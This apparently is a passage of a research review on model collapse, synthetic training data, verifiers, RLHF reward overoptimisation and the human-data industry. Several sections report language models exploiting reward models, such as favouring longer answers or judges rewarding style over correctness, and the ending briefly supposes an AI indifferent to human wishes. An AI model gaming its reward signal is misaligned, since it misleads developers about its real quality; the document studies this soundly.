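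| Training data in later rounds | Perplexity in round 4 |
|---|---|
| Original stories plus all model output so far | 5.7 |
| Newest output only, in a set of constant size | 10.9 |
| Newest output only, in a set that grows each round | 8.8 |
| Newest output only, constant size, at a low temperature | 337 |

When the data were replaced, perplexity had reached 18 by the tenth round at the normal temperature and about 19,000 at the low one. The larger models followed the same pattern. The biggest model's perplexity rose from 5.5 to 9.3 by the fourth round when its data were replaced, but improved to 4.9 when the data accumulated.

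GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories in this experiment. The results therefore show what happens when a developer discards a good collection of text, but they don't isolate anything special about human writing.

### Keeping the original data

Accumulation prevented the decline in these language models and made them slightly better. The improvement may have come from longer training, since each later model had more text to go through, rather than from anything new in the added stories.

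Gerstgrasser and colleagues use linear regression to explain why keeping the old data makes such a difference. In this setting, a model learns to predict a number from d inputs, using T examples per round that contain random noise with variance σ². Its predictions supply the answers in the next round's examples, with new noise added. If each round's data replace the old data, the expected squared error after n rounds is

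σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

and if the data accumulate, it is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²)

Dohmatob and colleagues derived the formula for replacement in earlier work, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the one for accumulation. Under replacement, each generation contains all the noise from earlier generations and adds its own. Under accumulation, the noise from round i affects only 1/i of the pool, which becomes 1/i² when the error is squared. The sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

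They also consider an intermediate arrangement in which the developer discards the old data but generates a larger synthetic set each time, with n times the original number of examples in round n. The squares then disappear from the sum. The error still grows without limit, but only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Relative to the first model's error, the results are:

| Rounds | Replace, constant size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate |
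|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.64 |

Faster growth in data could keep the error bounded even if each round's data replaced the last. In *Context Collapse* (2025), a master's thesis on the mathematics of these loops, Ott concludes that collapse occurs unless developers keep their data or the amount of data grows fast enough. In the regression example, each round adds an error roughly inversely proportional to the size of its data set. Villalobos and colleagues found that training sets had grown 2.4-fold each year. If each round's set grew by that factor, the total error would stay below 1.72 times the first round's error (1 + 1/2.4 + 1/2.4² + …). This calculation covers only statistical error, and a model that misrepresents its data would still pass on the misrepresentation, however much text it generated.

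Results for other kinds of data mostly agree. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models to generate the shapes of molecules, replacement did most of its damage in the first round that used synthetic data, while accumulation kept the error roughly constant for eight rounds. With pictures of faces, replacement eventually left the model producing nearly the same face every time, while accumulation greatly slowed the decline but did not stop it. Glasses and other accessories largely disappeared from the generated faces, although the model could still reproduce them accurately from a photograph.

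Gerstgrasser and colleagues also dispute the conclusion of an influential 2023 paper by Alemohammad and colleagues, *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. By their account, the paper compared what happens when synthetic data replaces all the real data, when it is added to a fixed set of real data, and when new real data is supplied in each round. In one experiment, the image generator StyleGAN2 trained on a fixed set of face photographs plus a growing collection of its own pictures. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that keeping the same photographs only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues think that the error in that experiment levels off at a relatively low value. A finite number of rounds cannot prove that the error will stay level, but if it does, the decline is a much smaller problem than one that continues.

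Kazdan and colleagues then tested accumulation in the settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used to warn of collapse. For a Gaussian with n samples per round, they prove that the expected variance under accumulation settles at

σ² × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

With 100 samples per round, accumulating data preserves at least 98.4% of the original variance, no matter how many rounds follow. With ten samples, it preserves at least 84%. The researchers also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of instructions and answers. Over ten rounds, the models got steadily worse when new data replaced the old, but not when it was added to the old. A model with 27 billion parameters is still small by 2026 standards, but it is over 200 times the size of those in the earlier language experiments.

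A stable average can hide losses in rare categories. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, studied image generators that train each round on a fixed number of new real pictures and a fixed number of pictures from the previous model, some of which the researchers had distorted. In one experiment with pictures of clothing, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Distorted pictures of other items had entered the category as real-looking bags left it, so a developer who only counted bags would have missed the loss.

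### Training on a fixed budget

Accumulating data takes more computing each round. If each round adds as much text as the original collection contained, the tenth model trains on ten times as much as the first. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested keeping everything in the pool but training each new model on a random sample of constant size. They tried this with Gaussians, linear regression, a simple method of curve fitting, and two kinds of language-model training.

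In all five cases, the fixed budget gave better results than replacement but worse than full accumulation. The error usually levelled off, but at a higher value than under full accumulation. This makes sense because the original data are still available but become a smaller part of each sample. If every round adds the same amount of data, the original data make up about 10% of a random sample in the tenth round and 1% in the hundredth.

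In practice, a developer with a copy of the web saved before chatbots became common can include all of it in every training run, instead of sampling at random, and fill only the rest of the run with newer text that mixes human and AI writing. Shumailov and colleagues note that this gives an advantage to companies that collected their data early.

Kazdan and colleagues tested whether the number of real examples or their share of the training data matters more. They generated 55,000 synthetic examples with a fine-tuned Gemma 2 model, mixed them with real examples in different proportions, and trained new models on the mixtures. Both factors affected the results, but the number of real examples explained more of the variation (59% against 34%). With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding roughly 1,024 synthetic ones helped. With more than 1,024 real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always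 hurt. Sometimes removing all the synthetic examples improved a model more than doubling the real ones did.

This was a single round, so it provides little evidence about collapse over generations. But it shows that synthetic text can help a model when real text is scarce and harm it when real text is not scarce, so a developer can hurt a model by mixing in synthetic text even if there is no risk of runaway decline.

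None of these experiments checked the synthetic data for quality, but developers normally filter their training data, and a reliable verifier can change the results considerably. Kazdan and colleagues therefore call their own setup pessimistic. In a summary for general readers, they go further and say that collapse is unlikely to hold back future models, because nobody is going to delete the internet's human writing en masse. This is a good reason not to fear runaway collapse, but it doesn't show whether models can keep improving.

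### How small the share of new real data can be

With accumulation alone, no model in the regression example becomes more accurate than the first one. To approach the truth, a model needs new real data. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) calculate how much is needed when the true distribution is a Gaussian. In round t, a fraction αₜ of the new batch comes from the current model and the rest from the true distribution. All batches go into one pool, and the next model is fitted to that pool without information about which samples are real.

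They ask when the estimates are consistent, meaning that their error goes to zero as the rounds continue. The answer is that the sum

Σ (1 − αₜ) × (size of batch t) / (size of the pool after adding it)

has to be infinite. Each term is the share of the pool that consists of newly added real samples. If all batches are the same size, the batch in round t makes up about 1/t of the pool, so the condition becomes

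Σ (1 − αₜ)/t = ∞

Any constant share of real data meets this condition, even 1%. The share can also shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. A share of 1/ln(t + 2) in round t meets the condition, but 1/√t shrinks too fast. After a million rounds, the first leaves about 7% real data in each new batch, and the second leaves 0.1%.

Infinitely many rounds are no use to a developer, however, and for finite numbers Turgeman and Tirer's results are much less comforting. As long as less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error in the mean falls at the normal rate, and halving it takes about twice as much data. Above one half, the error falls more slowly, and halving it requires multiplying the data by

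2^(1/[2(1 − α)])

This is a factor of 4 if 75% of each batch is synthetic, 32 at 90%, and about 10¹⁵ at 99%. In the calculation in the previous section, new human writing makes up about 8% of the text that a developer adds in 2028. If the other 92% came from models and nobody could tell the two apart, halving the error would take about 76 times as much data. (The formula assumes batches of equal size, which real developers don't use, so this is only an illustration.)

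Detecting and removing synthetic text would avoid much of this harm. When the pool holds a million samples and 90 to 95% of each batch is synthetic, discarding the synthetic samples would help as much as having about 1,000 times more real data. But Turgeman and Tirer consider reliable detection of AI output an unsolved problem.

Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on small photographs, with results that partly match the theory. Without new real photographs, the quality of the output never improved, but it did not decline without limit. When every round included some new real photographs, quality was always better than in the first round, but improvement eventually stopped if the synthetic share was high. The theory does not predict that plateau, and they suggest that a better model or training method might fix it.

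### Strong and weak claims about synthetic data

These results seem to contradict a more pessimistic part of the literature. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) state that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, that larger models are more prone to amplify it, and that it is generally irreversible. Turgeman and Tirer cite another such paper, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2025), to support their conclusion that estimates do not converge on the truth if no real data arrive after the first round.

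The findings conflict partly because researchers define "collapse" differently. Some say a model has collapsed if synthetic data makes it worse than it would otherwise have been. A small amount of synthetic data may do this without making each generation worse than the last.

The other part depends on where the synthetic data come from. Suppose someone estimates people's average height, and 1% of the measurements come from a tape that reads 10 centimetres too long. The estimate will be off by 0.1 centimetres, and taking more measurements in the same proportion will not help. If the synthetic data come from a source with a fixed error b and make up a constant share s of the total, the squared error cannot fall below s²b². In Turgeman and Tirer's setting, the source's error shrinks because each new batch comes from the latest model, which has learned from more real data than the previous one.

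Their model also has the right form, since it fits a Gaussian to Gaussian data. This removes two of the three sources of error and leaves only statistical error. A language model never represents human writing perfectly, and if successive models share the same mistake, new generations will not correct it as easily as they correct random sampling error. Real training probably lies between the two cases. Newer models correct many of their predecessors' errors, but AI-written pages containing those errors stay on the web.

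It is also unclear how broadly the claim of irreversibility applies. A model that has lost a rare fact cannot recover it from its own output, but its developer can restore an earlier set of weights or train a new model on an intact archive.

### Old archives and new human writing

There is strong evidence that AI systems need an archive of good data. Models that learn only from their predecessors' output get worse in nearly every experiment, a decline called model collapse, and keeping even 10% of the original text helps a lot. But to avoid this decline, models mostly need what people have already written, so a developer who has the archive doesn't need anyone to write more. A copy costs little compared with a training run, and an AI system that controlled its own computers could keep one too. If people stopped writing, model collapse alone would therefore give little reason to expect existing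 abilities to fall.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* also concludes that further data not generated by language models must remain available. This may well be true, but the paper's experiments do not test it. They compare keeping some of the original text with keeping none, and no generation of models is trained on new human writing.

Turgeman and Tirer's theory is a closer test of the need for new data because it allows new real samples in every round. Without new data, the expected squared error in the mean stays between one and two times its value after the first round, so a larger archive lowers the limit on the error. With new data, the error can fall towards zero. On this evidence, cutting off new data stops improvement but doesn't cause a continuing decline.

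But in this theory, a real sample is just another independent draw from a fixed distribution. A page from 1990 that the developer had not used before would work as well as one from this morning, so the theory does not account for the need for current facts. The mathematics also does not require the new samples to come from people rather than instruments.

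## Why checking changes what synthetic data can do

Filtering a model's output before training on it can bring in information that the model lacks, which copying cannot do.

### What copying cannot add

The mutual information I(X; Z) is the average number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. Let X be the facts a developer wants a model to learn, D the training data and Z the trained model. If training uses nothing connected with X except D, then

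I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

This is the data-processing inequality. It holds for any procedure that turns D into Z, including one that makes random choices. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. There are two ways to write the information about X that D and Z carry together:

I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

The vertical bar means "given". Someone who already has D learns nothing more about X from Z, so the second term on the left is zero. The model's information about X is therefore the data's information about X minus whatever training did not capture.

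The same rule applies when a model Zₜ writes all the training data for its successor Zₜ₊₁:

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ)

If a model has no information about who won an election, a successor trained on a million pages of its writing cannot learn who won from those pages. Li and colleagues describe collapse as the predicted outcome of repeatedly training models on model output in this way. The inequality alone does not imply a decline, since it allows the information to stay constant. The decline comes from sampling and fitting errors.

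### Computation and outside signals

The inequality assumes that anyone who has the data can immediately draw every conclusion from it. By that standard, AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, learned almost nothing, because the rules of chess already determine which moves are best. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) think this shows that the usual measures leave something out. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, they propose another measure, epiplexity, for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

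One experiment trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells, each on or off, after 48 steps of a fixed rule. Under one rule, the models learned the simple pattern quickly and had nothing left to learn. Under another, the result looked random to the models, and they made no progress. Under a third, they kept improving and learned far more structure. The three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run. Computation can therefore produce data worth learning from, but only about what the starting material already implies, so a model could get better at long division this way but couldn't learn today's exchange rate.

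A developer can also let in a signal S from outside, such as a verifier's verdicts. The limit then becomes

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

where the last term is what the verdicts add to the data. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and less if it is easy to predict. If a model is right with probability g, a perfect checker's verdict carries −g log₂ g − (1 − g) log₂(1 − g) bits about whether the answer is right. This is 0.88 bits if g is 30% but only 0.08 if g is 1%, so a verifier contributes little when the model almost always fails.

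Li and colleagues count any such verifier as an outside signal, but a proof checker and a thermometer provide different kinds of signal. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could predict a proof checker's verdict, because it follows from fixed rules, but could not predict tomorrow's thermometer reading exactly. A proof checker therefore mainly helps a model find out what its knowledge implies, while an instrument can supply facts that the record does not contain.

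### Generate, check, keep, retrain

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a large set of questions, usually several times each and with some randomness, so that the answers differ.
2. A verifier accepts or rejects each answer.
3. The developer keeps the accepted answers and discards the rest.
4. The developer trains the model on the answers that remain, and may then start again with the improved model.

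In a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the verdicts directly determine how the weights change. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, so the model also learns from its rejected answers.

Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and a checker passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 300 are right and 285 of those pass. Of the 700 wrong answers, 70 pass. The developer keeps 355 answers, of which 285, or 80%, are right. In general, if the checker passes a share φ of right answers and ψ of wrong ones, the share of right answers among those kept is

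gφ / [gφ + (1 − g)ψ]

The result gets worse quickly as the checker lets more wrong answers through:

| Wrong answers that pass | Kept answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 30% | 58% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 95% | 30% |

In the last row, the checker passes right and wrong answers equally often, so checking doesn't raise the share of right answers. The original checker would also give much worse results with a weaker model. If only 5% of that model's answers were right, two-thirds of those the checker passed would be wrong.

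Repeating the cycle helps a great deal if the checker's mistakes are random. Suppose the retrained model gives right and wrong answers in the same proportions as its training set. After a second round of checking, 97.5% of the kept answers are right. But suppose the 70 wrong answers that passed all came from one error that the checker also makes, so it always accepts them. The first round still gives 80%, but each later round gives slightly less than the one before, because the checker rejects a few right answers and none of the wrong ones.

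The retrained model may also score below 80% on new questions. Checking can only select from the answers the model produces, so most of the kept answers are to questions it could sometimes answer before retraining.

Li and colleagues' experience with AI judges fits this distinction between random and systematic errors. They had one judge score 1,000 answers against lists of requirements, 16 times each. It gave identical verdicts every time for only 24% of the answers, yet a model trained with its scores still improved and generalised well. They trained another judge on right answers from one family of models and wrong answers from another. Because the right answers were longer and more detailed, the judge learned to recognise length and style rather than correctness, though its written reasoning still looked like careful mathematics. The problem went away when they rebalanced the examples.

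They also trained a judge repeatedly on its own past verdicts, with no outside correction. It became harsher each round until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers had not changed. They describe these cases only briefly, so it is hard to say how common such failures are.

### Experiments with imperfect verifiers

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, tested whether a model can check its own answers. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, a standard calculation in linear algebra. Its first answer was within 1% of the correct one in 20.2% of cases. When it generated 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate in only 19.2%. The model's own probabilities therefore did not help to pick out the accurate candidates.

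They then trained new models on its answers to other matrices. Even 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times the size of the original training set, produced a model worse than the one that generated them. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tried checkers that passed every good answer and a fixed share of bad ones. Models trained on 10 million answers that passed these checkers beat the original model as long as no more than roughly half of the bad answers got through.

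This was better than their theory predicts. For a task with two possible answers and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues prove that training succeeds if the model's error rate is below

1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and otherwise teaches the new model the exact opposite of the truth. The condition amounts to requiring that more than half of the kept answers be right. The checker in the 80% example could cope with a model that was wrong up to 90% of the time. In the eigenvalue experiment, the model was wrong about 80% of the time, so by this formula the checker should have had to reject at least three-quarters of the bad answers. One possible reason it could be more lenient is that wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, whereas with only two options all the wrong answers to a question agree.

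In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 to summarise news using an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles, then had it write summaries for all of them. They kept the eighth of these summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones. A model trained on this selection did better than one trained on all the professional summaries. But the selection required comparing the model's summaries with the professional ones, so the method still depended on human writing.

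When Feng and colleagues used the newer Llama 3 as the checker, the results were no better than random selection, although Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2. Llama 2 did better at selecting from its own summaries, so a model that is better at writing summaries is not necessarily better at selecting them. Feng and colleagues attribute part of Llama 2's result to the articles it had not seen in training, which added new information.

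### Convergence towards the verifier

A judge that never changes cannot drift, but its mistakes still matter. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a model that estimates a set of numbers θ* by linear regression. The verifier has its own estimate, θ_c, which they call its knowledge centre, and rejects data points too far from what θ_c predicts. They prove that the model's estimate after k rounds, θₖ, satisfies

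E‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + sampling noise

where ρ is less than 1. If each round uses more data than the last, without limit, the noise disappears and the model ends up at θ_c rather than at the truth, θ*. A stricter verifier gets it there faster but doesn't change the destination.

A biased verifier can improve a model at first and then make it worse. Suppose the model's estimate starts 4 units too low, the verifier's is 1 unit too high, and each round closes a fifth of the gap between them. The model is almost exactly right after seven rounds but nearly a full unit too high after twenty. A developer who saw only the first seven rounds would expect further improvement.

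Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 pictures of handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a verifier trained on 60,000 real pictures kept the most realistic tenth of the output for retraining. The generator reached 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real pictures, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for one trained directly on all 60,000. Without the verifier, quality fell sharply. Verifiers trained on fewer real pictures gave smaller improvements, and with the weakest ones quality stalled early or declined. The verifier's choices in effect let the generator learn from thousands of real pictures that were not in its own training data.

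A similar pattern appeared in news summaries written by a small language model. Over 15 rounds, training on summaries selected by comparison with human-written ones improved the results until they levelled off, while training on unfiltered summaries made little difference. As in the other experiments, the verifier relied on information that people had already supplied.

### Synthetic text in pretraining

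Most synthetic text in pretraining has no verifier to check whether it is true, but it often has a human source. A model rewrites an existing web page as an encyclopedia article, a list of questions and answers, or a maths problem. The alternative is to have a model write new text from a topic or an outline.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared rewritten web pages with ordinary web text by training over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. With enough data, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss (prediction error) 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on web text alone.

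Newly written textbooks did worse. Models trained only on them, or on mixtures that were two-thirds textbook, made markedly larger prediction errors than models trained on web text alone. A one-third share did help after about 20 billion tokens. Even these textbooks depended on human sources, because their topics came from web pages and the model that wrote them had learned from human text. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of synthetic data, since the ordinary web text was unfiltered and rewriting partly cleans it up.

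In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) started from better web pages. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half original and half rewritten, and averaged their scores on 12 tests. DCLM, the best of the ordinary web collections, scored 13.77. Rewriting pages as maths problems gave 15.31 and rewriting them as tables gave 14.83, but some other kinds of rewriting scored below DCLM. A model of 1 billion parameters was about as good at rewriting as one of 27 billion. The larger model should have had a clear advantage if the benefit came from the rewriting model's own knowledge, so rewriting seems to help mainly by making what is already on the page easier to learn.

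Developers have adopted synthetic text on a large scale. According to Niklaus and colleagues, the makers of the Nemotron-CC data set rewrote two trillion tokens, and several recent models used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pretraining. Microsoft's Phi models rely more on newly written, textbook-style material. Kang and colleagues note that the Phi-4 report credits this material with better reasoning but acknowledges weaker factual grounding and a greater risk of made-up statements.

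Rewriting can lose or distort things too. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the rewritten versions averaged 708 tokens against 1,243 for the originals, partly because of a length limit, and the training mixture also kept the originals. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a system that rewards the rewriting model for staying faithful to its source and for covering what the model in training has yet to learn. The human document is the standard for checking the rewrite, so the system can get more training data from an old archive but does not make the archive more current.

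### Which verifiers need living people

Li and colleagues argue that the main bottleneck for synthetic data is now the capacity to verify it, and that progress is fastest where reliable checks are cheap, as in mathematics and programming. How far synthetic data can replace continuing human output therefore depends on which checks work without people:

- **Compiler:** It checks whether a program is valid code and needs no living people. Checking whether the program does its job also requires tests, which people or machines have to write beforehand.
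- **Proof checker:** It needs no living people, but it can't tell whether the theorem expresses what someone meant.
- **Simulator:** It can test a design without people, but a model trained on its verdicts will learn any errors in the laws its makers programmed.
- **Instrument:** It compares a prediction with the physical world and needs nobody's knowledge or opinion.
- **Market:** It needs living people if the question is what people will pay for. AI systems could trade among themselves, but their prices would then reflect their own demand.
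- **Human reader:** This verifier is a living person. A model trained on old reviews can only estimate a reader's response.

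## Human feedback and judgement

People can judge things that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is reasonable. But human judgement is slow and expensive, and training a model requires ratings for a huge number of answers. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human ratings and train a second model to predict the rest.

### From ratings to rewards

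This method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, divide it into three steps:

1. The language model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a person marks the better one.
2. The developer trains a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, to agree with these choices.
3. The developer adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

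The second step normally uses the Bradley-Terry formula. If R(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₀ to y₁ is

P(y₀ preferred to y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp[R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)])

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

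In the third step, the language model usually earns

R(x, y) − λ log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π₀ and π are the probabilities that the model gave to the answer before this step and gives to it now. The second term is a penalty, with strength λ, for moving far from the original model. Developers add it because the reward model has learned only from ratings of the original model's answers, and its scores for very different answers may be wrong.

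### Why old ratings wear out

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurement of this problem. Because human ratings would have cost too much, the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models. As optimisation continued, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, while those from the 6-billion-parameter model rose at first and then fell.

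They measured how far a language model had moved by d, where d² is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over its new answers. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

with two fitted constants, α and β. This curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). A model that moves about 2.7 times as far as that has lost everything it gained. In a simpler method, the system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. There the curve was d(α − βd), and the gain disappears at twice the best distance. Gao and colleagues chose this second formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

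Length can cause such a decline, because a reward model may learn to favour longer answers, as the judge trained by Li and colleagues did. The language model then writes longer and longer answers, well beyond the length that is useful.

Rating more answers delayed the decline, but training repeatedly on the same ratings did not. Four passes over one set of comparisons gave the same true score as a single pass, while four times as many comparisons gave a much higher score. Methods that skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons have the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' curve to results from these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge of true quality.

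The obvious remedy is to collect new ratings of the model's latest answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the true score. By that formula, four rounds would quadruple the best score a model could reach, though they expected the formula to fail if k became too large. Wolf and colleagues, who also used a model in place of human raters, found that new ratings made the reward models more reliable, but the gains shrank after three rounds. The best approach was to keep all the old ratings, add the new ones and restart from the original language model each time. Models that had already learned to exploit a reward model rarely recovered.

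Developers can also get more out of old ratings. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to the rated answers that the current model is likely to write. This raised the final reward without new ratings. But reweighting can't help with a kind of answer that nobody has rated.

Sheer quantity brings small returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement that M comparisons can support, which is roughly proportional to

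√min(log M, K)

where K is the amount of movement the developer allows, measured as d² is above. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit by only about 41%, even if K is large. Their experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fitted this pattern well, though log M without the square root often fitted almost as well. The theory assumes that the developer chooses the pairs in advance. Ratings aimed at the model's latest mistakes might be worth more.

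In all these experiments, the judge of true quality was a model whose preferences never changed. The old ratings became less useful because the language model had started to write new kinds of answer, and new judgements from the judge model were enough to fix this. The experiments therefore show that training needs fresh judgement, but not that it has to come from people. Human ratings also become outdated because people change their minds.

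### Substitutes for human raters

One substitute for human feedback is an AI judge that follows written principles. Anthropic used this approach in Constitutional AI (2022). In *Open Rubric System* (2026), a model compares two answers by reasoning from an explicit set of general instructions, the "meta-rubric". The paper also describes earlier systems in which the model being trained scores its own answers. People write the principles once and revise them when they dislike the results. The judge has also learned from human text how to apply words such as "helpful". Without revisions, the system can run indefinitely, but the model will also learn the judge's mistakes, as with any fixed verifier.

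Automatic checks remove the judge's discretion, but *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that they work only where there is a verifiable right answer. Somebody has to supply each problem with its solution or tests, but only once. When a model solves a problem every time, all its answers earn the same reward, so the problem is no longer useful for training. A developer who relies on automatic checks therefore needs a continuing supply of harder problems, which may or may not come from people.

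Rubrics extend this approach to questions without a single right answer. A rubric is a list of criteria cⱼ with weights wⱼ that add up to 1, and the reward for an answer ŷ to prompt x is

r(x, ŷ) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, ŷ)

Suppose a doctor writes a rubric for a question about a child's fever. It gives 0.5 for naming the danger signs, 0.3 for the correct dose of medicine and 0.2 for plain language. An answer that gets only the dose wrong earns 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an automatic check is a rubric with one criterion. The doctor writes the rubric once, and a model can apply it to any number of answers. But new kinds of question need new rubrics, and an old rubric becomes wrong when medical advice changes.

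The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which expert-written rubrics replaced program checks for complicated instructions. The benefits carried over to AI agent tests that the models had not trained on, for models of 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. Rubrics can help even in mathematics, by penalising faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

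All three substitutes reduce the number of human judgements per answer, but developers still have to find out whether people like the finished product. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the product against human judgements kept out of training, because a high score from a reward model is not enough.

### What developers still buy from people

Developers were paying far more for human expertise in 2026 than a year or two earlier. Surge AI, which sells human ratings and other training data, took in over $1 billion in 2024, and its rival Scale AI reported $870 million (Vinn and Hu, 2025, for Reuters). Mercor, founded in 2023, hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The Information took that figure from a financial document, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*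 (茄子, 2026). About 91% of the money came from AI model developers, and Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

Mercor had more than 30,000 contractors in February 2026 and paid them over $1.5 million a day, according to a Business Insider report relayed in Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026). That averages about $50 per contractor per day, and rates run up to $100 an hour, so most contractors presumably work only occasionally. Innodata, a smaller, publicly traded company, reported first-quarter revenue of $90.1 million, up 54% from a year earlier, according to IBTimes Australia's *Innodata (INOD) Stock Surges 25% on Massive AI Data Wins* (2026).

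A manager at Scale AI told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that over half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. Much of this work is building environments, which are practice versions of the places where an AI agent will work. An environment for online banking, for example, has to reproduce nearly every step a customer might take. A model can then practise in it without a person watching. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs such environments, in July 2026. Some researchers think environments could replace human feedback for certain tasks, so Mercor may have been buying a competitor to its own main product.

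Mercor's chief executive claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but sales figures up to 2026 support the claim. Those figures somewhat overstate the human contribution, because companies in this market also sell machine-made data. Micro1, whose annualised revenue grew from $100 million to $500 million in eight months, is moving towards products such as automatic descriptions of videos, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Inc. Russia.

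The same report gives annualised revenue of $2 billion for Mercor and over $1 billion for Handshake, another supplier of experts. With Micro1, the total is about $3.5 billion a year. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic alone was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure by the third quarter of 2026. Human expertise is thus a fairly small part of the cost of developing AI, but sales figures don't show how much worse the models would be without it.

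### Three uses of feedback

Developers use human feedback to teach a model what people want, to confirm what is true, and to supply useful tasks. A lawyer who writes a contract exercise and corrects the model's draft may do all three, but these uses don't create the same kind of dependence on people.

Teaching a model what people want is the only use of human feedback that requires living people by definition. Old ratings record what somebody wanted at the time. People's wishes change with age and circumstances, and nobody has a settled opinion of an invention before hearing about it. A system could predict new wishes from old ones, perhaps very well, but whether the prediction is right depends on what living people want. They don't have to fill in rating forms, since a system can also learn from what they buy or complain about.

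Human judgement does not determine whether a proof is valid or whether a drug kills a bacterium. People certify such results today because they are often the best available judges. Whether a task is worth doing depends on whose goals it serves. If a system's goal is to please people, choosing tasks is part of finding out what they want. A system with another goal can look for obstacles to that goal, or set itself exercises, as programs do in self-play.

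A system therefore needs to know what people want only if developers built it to satisfy people or people pay it to do so. A chatbot that misjudges what its users want, for example, loses users. A system that cared about human wishes but was unsure of them might even have reason to defer to people. A system that was indifferent to human wishes would need to know them only to predict what people will do.

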